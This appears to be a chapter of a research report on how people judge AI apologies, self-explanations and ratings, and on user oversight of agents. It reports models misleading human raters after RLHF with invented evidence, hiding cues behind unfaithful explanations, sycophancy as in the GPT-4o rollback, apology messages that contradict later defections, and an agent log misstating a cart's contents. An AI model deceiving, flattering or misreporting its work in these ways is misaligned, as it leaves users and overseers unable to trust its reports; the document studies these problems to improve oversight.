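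The study measured which apology people preferred, not whether they relied on the chatbot afterwards. Participants could not choose a response without an apology, though a few complained about length, which suggests that some might have done so. The researchers made up both the mistakes and their causes, so the study could not test whether people prefer true explanations to false ones. A real assistant's explanation of why it failed can be as unfaithful as its other explanations, and these results give no reason to think that users would like an unfaithful one any less.

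### A chatbot that corrects itself

An assistant that corrects its own mistake unprompted differs from one that apologises after a complaint. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. Between two rounds of small talk, Drew made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction then came from Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry. All ratings used seven-point scales.

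| Source of the correction | Change in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections changed people's belief in the false claim by similar amounts, but people rated Drew as more trustworthy and more expert when Drew delivered the correction. Those differences were statistically significant, but the tests cover only 102 people, and the main text doesn't account for the other 18.

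Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their design can't establish this, because participants rated Drew's credibility only once, at the end, and every group received a correction. Self-correction may have raised Drew's ratings, or correction by someone else may have lowered them. A group that never learned of the mistake might have given Drew the highest ratings.

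Participants drew conclusions about Drew from the correction. When Drew corrected itself, one participant wrote that its willingness to check its own statements "makes him appear more honest", and another that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". When Dr. Kerry gave the correction instead, one participant decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" a wish to lie. The researchers had chosen the false claims in advance and had arranged Drew's self-correction. Drew made the same mistakes in both groups, so nothing about its honesty could have justified these opposite conclusions.

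Outside an experiment, some extra trust would be reasonable. A system that catches its own errors without prompting is more useful than one that depends on others to catch them. Seeing one correction gives a user some evidence of this general ability, but the evidence is weak, and it would be weaker still if the user had pointed out the mistake first, as Alice did.

Users may even think an agent is more capable if it corrects its own errors than if it makes none. Sen and Lee cite research by Bluvstein and colleagues that found this effect in text conversations. The reaction is understandable, because an agent that makes no errors can't show that it can fix them, but it would be a mistake if it led people to prefer the less accurate agent.

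Rapport also seemed to matter. People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew delivered the correction. The evidence is a modest correlation of 0.38 in roughly a third of the sample. Sen and Lee advise designers to build rapport so that users take later corrections seriously. But all of Drew's corrections were true, and rapport might also make a false one more persuasive.

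### Apologies and improvement in robots

Unlike these two chatbot experiments, studies of robots have tested apologies over repeated failures. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from failures, reviews some of the findings. Apologies in which a robot accepts the blame can restore trust better than denials, and a denial can be worse than no response. But apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate. A robot that breaks a promise also loses more trust than one that tried a simpler way to repair trust.

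These findings suggest that people don't keep accepting a machine's apologies if nothing changes. They also suggest that people treat a machine's promise as a commitment, because breaking it reduces trust more than the error alone would.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. *AI Apology*, a review by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment by Kraus and colleagues that compared three kinds of explanation and found that only a technical one, "my sensor information was unclear", improved trust. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study by Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song in which human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents regained more by blaming their circumstances. An agent's appearance doesn't determine why it failed, so participants' trust in that study can't have depended only on whether the explanation was correct.

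Better performance seems to restore trust more effectively than any wording. Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust in a robot after repeated failures. They contrast it with an experiment by Pareek and colleagues on AI advice, in which trust rose above its starting level after the system showed improvement. The two experiments used different systems and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Users would be right to trust the system more than they did at the start if it really had become better since then.

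### Whether an apology predicts better behaviour

An apology could be worth believing, whatever the reason for it, if models behaved better after apologising. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, looked for this link in the prisoner's dilemma, this time without human players. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had ended. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list. After seeing each other's choices and messages, both copies decided whether to cooperate.

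The table shows how often a model cooperated after a round in which it had defected.

| Model | Apologised after defecting alone | Apologised after both defected | Did not apologise after both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% | Too few cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% | Too few cases |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% | 94% |

Claude was more likely to cooperate next if it apologised after defecting, but Mistral was less likely to if it apologised after both players had defected. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting and almost always cooperated next, so it is unclear whether they would have cooperated less without an apology. Mistral also apologised nearly every time it had cooperated and its partner had defected, but it then cooperated only about 20% of the time.

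Some messages contradicted the choices that followed. Mistral wrote "Let's cooperate next round" and then defected. In another game, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defecting. Ufeoshi and colleagues don't treat these mismatches as proof of deceit, since some may come from confusion about the rules.

In a second experiment, an apologising model could take over some of its partner's penalty points, which should make the apology more convincing. After defecting alone, GPT-5.5 took points in 29 of 30 games and cooperated in all 29. Mistral took points in all 30 and cooperated in 18, while Claude took points in 14 and cooperated in 5 of those. Taking the points was a small sacrifice because they didn't affect anything later.

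These associations come from very short games between copies of the same model, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary chats. They do show how little a reader can learn from the wording. Someone who took "I want to rebuild trust" as a sign that the model would cooperate would have been right almost always with GPT-5.5 but only about half the time with Mistral.

### Grok's apology

In early January 2026, several news outlets reported an apology from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images, and it often did. A post from Grok's account then expressed deep regret over one image of two young girls, called it "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter.

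Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that a user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note". Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok wrote a post dismissing the image as "just pixels". Although both were signed as statements from Grok, neither was evidence of xAI's position.

Much of the coverage treated Grok as a spokesperson. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, in the newsletter The Present Age, lists examples, including a Newsweek headline describing Grok as apologising and a CNBC report that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. Fatimah (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW, in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, that Grok was "searching for solutions". A Reuters story, which the Deccan Herald ran as *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of minors in minimal clothing*, quoted Grok's assurance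 that improvements were under way. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies".

The Present Age argues that such headlines let xAI's executives avoid answering for their product. The criticism is fair, because readers got an assurance that the company hadn't given. The headlines are weaker evidence of what journalists believed, since "Grok says" may just be a convenient way to attribute a quotation. The coverage also varied. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that the apology came in response to a user's request, and Techdirt says Reuters later changed its headline.

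Grok's later behavior did not match the assurance. Several days after the apology, it published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, according to a Wired count cited by Techdirt. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that xAI announced restrictions on 14 January. Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and found that it still sometimes made such images, even when they told it that the people in them did not consent. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* adds that Grok's public account was no longer producing them in the same large numbers.

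Changes did come, so Grok's statement that xAI was working on the problem may have been partly true. But readers in early January had no good reason to believe it just because Grok said it. They needed a statement from xAI, which could be held accountable for it, or tests like those the reporters ran.

### When renewed trust is warranted

Users have reason to treat an apology, a corrected answer and a promise to do better differently from one another. When the chatbot in Ashktorab and colleagues' scenario corrects Alice's reservation to 6:00 PM New York time, she can compare that with what she remembers booking or call the restaurant. If it matches, she can rely on it whether or not the chatbot apologized.

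The invented article is a harder case. After apologizing for it, the chatbot offers a second article, and Alice replies in the script, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" Nothing in the scenario suggests she has looked it up. She has just learned that this chatbot makes up references, so she has more reason to check the second article than she had with the first.

A chatbot's new answer may be no better than its first. Chatbots often apologise for answers that were right, so a user who objects to a correct answer may get an apology and a wrong answer in its place. If the user takes the apology as confirmation, they will become more confident in their mistake. Checking both answers against an outside source avoids this.

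A promise about future conduct deserves much less trust. "I'll double-check dates from now on" may affect the rest of the conversation, but it gives little reason to expect a change in later chats. The user would have better reason to expect one if the assistant had saved an instruction that carries over to new chats, or if the developer had fixed the fault and published tests of the fix. Otherwise, the user can judge only by the assistant's record, and a run of correct dates is equally good evidence whether or not the assistant apologised.

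## What follows for evaluation and training judged by people

Developers learn much of what they know about their assistants by asking people which answers they prefer, and they then train the assistants on those preferences. If people judge self-descriptions by how convincing they sound, training will push assistants towards ones that sound convincing.

### How ratings enter a model

People rate answers in several ways. In a paired comparison, someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Chat apps collect thumbs up and thumbs down from ordinary users. Chatbot Arena, a public website, lets visitors ask a question, shows them answers from two models, and ranks the models by their votes. Companies use such votes to evaluate, train and advertise their models, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

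People are too slow to grade every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate them. It gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula assumes that the chance of people preferring answer X to answer Y depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance of preferring X = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

If people prefer answer X to answer Y 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score X about one point higher. Developers then train the assistant to write higher-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

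In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of this training. It multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly the training favours higher scores, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose two answers, X and Y, start out equally likely and X scores one point higher. After training, the probability of X is 73% if β is 1, 88% if β is 2 and 95% if β is 3. Training can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into something the assistant does nearly every time.

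### What a rater can't see

In the earlier example, a student mentions that the teacher thinks the answer is B. Suppose this remark is what makes the assistant pick B, and the assistant writes two versions of its explanation. One discusses only electron shells, while the other adds that the assistant leaned towards B because of the teacher's opinion.

A rater who compares an explanation that gives only chemical reasons with one that admits a teacher's remark influenced the answer will probably prefer the first. That is reasonable, since a teacher's opinion is a poor argument about chemistry. The reward model learns to score such admissions lower, and training makes them rarer, but the remark still influences the answer. If the teacher is usually right, training even rewards the assistant for following the teacher, as long as the explanation leaves this out. This can happen even when raters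 are careful, because they can judge only the text.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested whether a reward model would favor unfaithful responses. Companies don't publish the reward models they use, so the study used GPT-4o as a substitute. GPT-4o judged responses in which a cue had changed a reasoning model's answer. It preferred the unfaithful ones 63% of the time for a Gemini model and 71% for a Qwen model.

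In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, maths problems along with a "math book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. They then had it write 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that a publicly available reward model scored highest. Selecting responses this way raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

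Much of that gain came from the model getting better at maths. Replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem lowered accuracy by 18.8 points without the selection and by 15.0 points with it, so selection didn't make the model depend more on the solution. The model still used the forbidden source and almost never mentioned it.

A second test gave a more worrying result. The model had to fill a gap with a male or female pronoun in sentences about people such as a toolmaker, with instructions not to rely on stereotypes. Selection raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, while admissions rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%. Here the model did depend more on the cue after selection. Naming the profession, instead of writing "person", raised the share of stereotyped answers by 7.6 points before selection and 20.9 points after.

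Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by adding to the reward model's input whether the answer changed when they removed the cue. This fix is sensible, but developers need to know which cue to remove, so they would already have to suspect the teacher's remark.

### How a less accurate style can win

Raters can also favour the wrong answers. In an invented example, a developer tests two styles of explanation on 1,000 questions each. Style A is right 70% of the time, while Style B is more persuasive but right only 65% of the time.

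| | Right answers | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 700 | 525 (75%) | 120 (40%) | 645 (64.5%) |
| Style B | 650 | 520 (80%) | 203 (58%) | 723 (72.3%) |

Style B's rating is almost eight points higher than style A's, and the whole lead comes from wrong answers. Raters approve 83 more wrong answers in style B than in style A, and five fewer right ones. If its approval rates stayed the same, style A would have to be right about 92% of the time to match style B's rating.

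Style B would also rank above style A on a leaderboard. If raters choose whichever answer they would approve, and pick at random when they would approve both or neither, style B wins about 54% of its comparisons with style A. A developer without an answer key would see only the last column and miss the problem, which is that raters approve right answers 35 percentage points more often than wrong ones in style A but only 22 points more often in style B.

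### Training on approval

Wen and colleagues found much the same in a real training run. They had Llama 2 7B, now a very old model, answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, then repeated the training with one built from ratings of this task. Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers from before and after the training. The judges could read the passage, had three minutes per question, and were paid double for a correct judgement.

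The researchers also trained a model to write programs, which ten students with experience of Python judged in up to ten minutes each.

| | Change in approval | Mistaken judgements | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, trained on ratings of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
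| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Accuracy barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports a drop of 1.8 points for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Together with the first row of the table, that figure shows that out of every 100 answers, raters approved about nine more wrong ones after training and practically no more right ones.

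Before training, when the model argued for a wrong answer, it often ended up supporting the other option or invented evidence that was irrelevant to the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, was more convincing. Readers are best at catching contradictions and irrelevant reasons, so training had removed the most useful warning signs.

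The programming result is weaker evidence about human ratings because the reward didn't come from people. The model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which imitated how the students checked programs. It learned to write code that passed the students' own tests and was harder to read.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead of for approval, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This makes the case against rewarding approval much stronger, because it shows that the trouble came from the reward and not from this kind of training in general.

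Later work has mostly added detail about the mechanism and hasn't repeated the experiment on people with current models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering". Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, so a simple check for false sentences would miss it.

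### Rewarding agreement

An assistant that says "I completely agree with you" is describing its own opinion, and the user can't check that either. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tends to endorse what the user believes even when the user is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage agreeing with users' mistakes. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

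So the reward models favoured the correction on most questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more responses made the model agree with the user's mistake more often on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less often on the others. RLHF can therefore reduce sycophancy on one topic and increase it on another, and an average over all topics would hide this.

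Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Such a rater may share the mistaken belief and prefer the answer that matches it. They haven't tested this, but it matters because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in chat apps and votes on Chatbot Arena come from the people who asked.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. According to the company, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

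OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

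The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of several causes, along with changes involving memory and fresher data, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates them. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed feedback more directly. It said it had focused too much on short-term reactions, and that the responses became "overly supportive but disingenuous" as a result.

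User ratings also helped the update pass its review. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The same kind of evidence had already shaped the model, so it was a poor check on the result.

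OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its review and to block launches over problems of behaviour even when user tests look good.

### Agreement without praise

The experiment on self-driving cars suggests that users sometimes recognise flattery and rate the assistant lower for it. An assistant that both praised people and adopted their opinions made them more sceptical, though the full paper also reports a less encouraging result.

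Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant gave a neutral overview and asked for their opinion. Then it either kept presenting both sides or followed an instruction to support the user's view, for example by telling a worried user only about the risks. It also either praised the user or kept a neutral tone. The table shows how users rated the assistant's authenticity on a seven-point scale.

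| | Presented both sides | Adopted the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Without praise | 3.71 | 4.09 |

When the assistant didn't praise people, they found it more authentic if it echoed their views than if it stayed balanced. Those who found it more authentic also tended to trust it more. But the echoing assistant had no opinion of its own to express, since it would have argued the opposite case to someone with the opposite view.

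These differences are under half a point and look unreliable. Participants rated the praising assistants as barely more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81), so it is odd that praise reversed the effect of agreement. If the pattern is real, though, training on ratings from such users would remove the compliments but leave the agreement, and the sycophancy might wrongly appear to be fixed.

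### Raters' reasons for their choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that asking raters to justify their choices is an effective safeguard. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, picked the better one each time and explained why. Four times per person, the page that asked for the explanation showed the rejected answer labelled as their choice.

Participants failed to object 91% of the time when the page replaced the answer they had chosen with the other one. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, for giving "specific and accurate information". Like the shoppers who compared identical stockings, raters can give a sensible reason that played no part in their choice.

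Missing the switch doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary. Some explanations fitted the answer the person had first chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the trick. Paid online workers may also see little point in complaining. But a developer can't treat a written justification as confirmation that the rating was sound.

Bad ratings are also hard to spot afterwards. Wu trained reward models on data in which some preferences had been reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy on the standard check by less than one percentage point. Reversing between a sixth and a third, depending on the model, was enough to halve the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers.

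### In defence of ratings

It still makes sense to ask people, because whether an explanation is clear, or a reply kind enough to be bearable, depends on the reader and can't be checked against an answer key. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025), people chose between feedback written by language models and by humans, on things like a piano performance, and preferred the models' version in 66% of trials. A developer of a writing assistant would want to know that. Complaints are also informative. OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

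Developers can also improve ratings by using expert raters, who catch mistakes that other readers miss. OpenAI's testers, for example, noticed something that its user tests didn't show. But the students who judged the programs could run the code, and the trained model still misled them more often. Expertise also doesn't let raters tell whether an explanation is faithful.

A second remedy is to adjust for style. Since 2024 Chatbot Arena has offered rankings that subtract the estimated effect of length and formatting, such as headings and bold text, on votes. There is a good case for this, because when Wu reversed half the preferences, leaving no information about quality in the data, the reward model still tended to give longer answers higher scores. But a statistical adjustment can only remove features someone has thought to count. It would do little about style B if its persuasiveness came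 from well-chosen reasons, and it may penalise answers that are longer because they are more helpful.

The most effective remedy is to reward answers that a computer can check, such as the result of a calculation or a program that has to pass a thorough set of tests. The reward then doesn't depend on a rater who can be fooled. But as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* points out, a reward based only on the final answer is the same whether or not the response admits what influenced it. That removes the pressure to hide an influence without creating any pressure to mention it. Most requests to assistants, such as for advice about a job or a quarrel, also have no checkable answer.

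Using language models as raters doesn't avoid the difficulty. Wu had models choose between answers and then pressed them to change their choices. Half of the 13 models in the main analysis switched in about 91% of cases or more.

### Ratings of honesty and character

If 85% of raters say a company's new assistant is honest, that is good evidence that it seemed honest to them. It is evidence that the assistant is honest only if raters give dishonest assistants lower marks, which has to be tested on cases where the truth is known. Planted hints and prediction tests can help supply such cases without relying on anyone's impression of the assistant. Comparing the ratings with the test results then shows whether readers could tell honest assistants from dishonest ones. Without such tests, ratings like those for the exam problems, where readers found one-sided explanations the most helpful, could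 mislead a developer.

Claims about character need even more evidence, because calling an assistant honest or fair describes how it behaves across many situations, including ones where the user would rather hear something else. Users usually rate one conversation at a time and don't see other people's. In the experiment by Sun and Wang, someone who feared self-driving cars and someone who loved them could each have talked to the same echoing assistant, found it sincere and rated it highly. A developer comparing the two transcripts would see that it had told each of them what they already thought.

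## What follows for oversight by users who are not experts

A developer can compare thousands of conversations to find out whether an assistant is honest, but a user checking whether it did what they asked usually has only one conversation, half of it written by the assistant. The problem grows when the assistant works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by, for example, editing files or using a web browser. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

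### Four jobs for the user

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee software agents. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent, watched it as it worked and reviewed the results afterwards. Someone who asks an agent to sort the family photos has similar oversight tasks but lacks a developer's skills.

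A user who approves a plan is relying on a stated intention. Pipeline Mag's *The AI Plan You Approve Is the One You Check Least* (2026) describes a mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that proposes a plan and edits nothing until the user agrees. If the agent then does something else, the user may have stopped watching because the plan looked fine. A plan can also state the agent's intentions accurately and still be bad. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which involving users in planning and execution helped to repair bad plans and fix errors, but their trust still didn't match how well the tasks turned out, possibly because plausible plans misled them. Taking part was also mentally demanding, and in some tasks it made the plans worse.

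A user who reviews finished work relies on the agent's account of what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result, even though participants could step in at any time.

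When a user asks why something went wrong, the assistant's answer is an after-the-fact explanation. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of holiday photos and explains that it mistook them for duplicates. The user turns off duplicate removal. If the real cause was a standing instruction to free up disk space, the agent may delete another folder.

Users have to notice misbehaviour before they can report it to the developer, and they often rely on the agent's own report to do so. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). About two thirds of those who used language models had come across false statements from them, and 58% of this group said they had recognised the statements by their poor quality. A well-written false report lacks that sign, so developers probably hear least about the most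 convincing ones. If the user asks the agent for a confession to send to the developer, that confession is another after-the-fact explanation, and the fault it describes may never have occurred.

### Checks that can't find the fault

Users who do check may check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, or visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, and often felt highly confident when they did. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

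Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom explained why people stop checking: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is sensible up to a point, because checking every step of a reliable agent's work can take more time than the agent saves. But users can't infer much about how an agent will do on a hard task from its good record on easy ones. Another interviewee resolved to verify more after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, but it's unclear from the interviews whether such resolutions last.

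### Whether people check plans less carefully

A September 2026 study by Lim, Shin and Hong, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, appears to show that people are worst at checking the reasoning format they like best. The researchers showed 50 students GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, including plain steps and a plan followed by the steps that carried it out. Some solutions were correct, and others contained a single error that the researchers had inserted. Participants picked the step they thought contained an error, or answered that there was none or that they couldn't tell.

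Pipeline Mag, in an article marked as AI-generated, reported that people were worst at noticing the AI's mistakes when they used the format they liked best. But its main evidence was the rate of false alarms (19.2% for plans and 7.7% for plain steps), which measures needless doubt, the opposite of over-trust. In this study, a false alarm meant that a participant looked at a correct solution and either marked a step as wrong or said they couldn't tell.

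| | Plain steps | Plan, then solution |
|---|---|---|
| Chose this format as most helpful overall | 11 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| Doubted a correct solution (false alarm) | 2 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Doubted a flawed solution | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Found the faulty step, if they picked one | 21 of 22 | 12 of 21 |
| Willingness to rely on the reasoning (1–5) | 4.04 | 3.88 |

The difference in false alarms is three responses and could easily be chance. People noticed that something was wrong about equally often with either format. They said they would rely on plans slightly less, contrary to the article's claim that they trusted plans more. Their stated intention to verify was slightly weaker for plans, by 0.2 points out of 5, but nobody measured whether they verified anything, so this doesn't establish the article's claim that they checked plans less.

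In this study, people had more trouble locating the error when they were shown plans, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. A user who knows that something is wrong with a plan, but not where, may correct the wrong part. But the figure for plans rests on only six edited solutions, and their errors may have been harder to classify. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan named the right kind of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps. The study also tested finished solutions to word problems, so it can't show how well people judge a plan before an agent acts on it.

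### Less trust, the same reliance

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested a remedy for over-trust in AI answers about research papers. Their tool breaks the answer and the papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks unsupported claims in the answer and relevant claims the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI-written texts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links to source passages.

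The researchers' average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail, compared with 4.22 with ordinary links, a significant difference. To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted how many words people added, deleted or replaced, ignoring very common ones:

reliance = 1 − (word changes ÷ length of the longer version)

People said they trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with ordinary links, but they kept about as much of its text. On a scale where an unedited draft scores 1, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, which is not a significant difference.

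Time pressure may explain part of this. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, a new answer took around 90 seconds to arrive, and more than half complained about time. One said they had depended on the AI more because of the limit. On this measure, a researcher who checks a sentence, finds it correct and leaves it alone also scores the same as one who never looked. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so they can't say whether people removed the right claims. With only 26 participants, they could also have missed a modest change in reliance.

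PaperTrail shows why questionnaires alone can't establish that a remedy works. A researcher who had used only the trust questionnaire would have called PaperTrail a success. The correlation between the trust people reported and how much of the AI's text they kept was 0.57 with ordinary links but 0.06 with PaperTrail. These figures are imprecise because the group was small, but they suggest that a remedy can break the connection between what people report and what they do.

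Lower trust is not an improvement if users only become warier of right and wrong answers alike. High ratings can also mislead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned Magentic-UI's display, and twelve people who tried the new version found errors faster. Their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A proper test has to record which right and wrong claims users accept, what they check, and how long it takes them.

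### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software for ranking job applicants. The requirement doesn't cover most everyday chats. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision with the 2026 amendments, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The system's provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

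None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

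Awareness of over-trust is a weak safeguard if users lack the means to act on it. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees knowingly accepted AI work without evaluating it and blamed a lack of discipline, saying, "I do not think it is an awareness problem." The power to override is more useful, but an employer who can overrule a ranking of job applicants still has to know when to do it. If the ranking comes with a false explanation that lists experience as the only factor, even an employer who understands automation bias may see no reason to intervene.

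### Comparing the remedies

For factual answers, links to outside evidence have the best experimental support, thanks to the large experiment by Kim and colleagues. But checking links takes time, and most participants in that experiment never opened one. Requiring people to press a button to check, as Liao and Sundar did with one group, may help. Users can't check on a web page, however, whether an agent left a file alone.

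A record made by other software is a better way for users to check what an agent did. The shopping cart, a file's version history and a bank statement don't depend on the agent's description of events. The log in the pizza order did, so a record isn't necessarily independent just because it is called a log. This conclusion rests mostly on how such records work, since none of the experiments described here compared them directly with an agent's account. Records also show what happened but not why, and long ones tire people out. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found Magentic-UI's reasoning text and screenshots repetitive and hard to return to after a break.

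To limit the work of oversight, *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that the agent ask for confirmation before steps that are ambiguous or can't be undone, and use drafts and trial runs where possible. For low-risk browsing, a log and a check afterwards may be enough. Reversible actions have an advantage over every kind of explanation because they protect a user who believed a false one. If the agent moved the holiday photos to a recycle bin, the user can get them back even if what it said about duplicates was false.

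Choosing carefully which outputs people review can save them a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To meet a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. But developers can't assume that every prompt for attention will help, because some of the uncertainty cues tested on medical answers made people check less.

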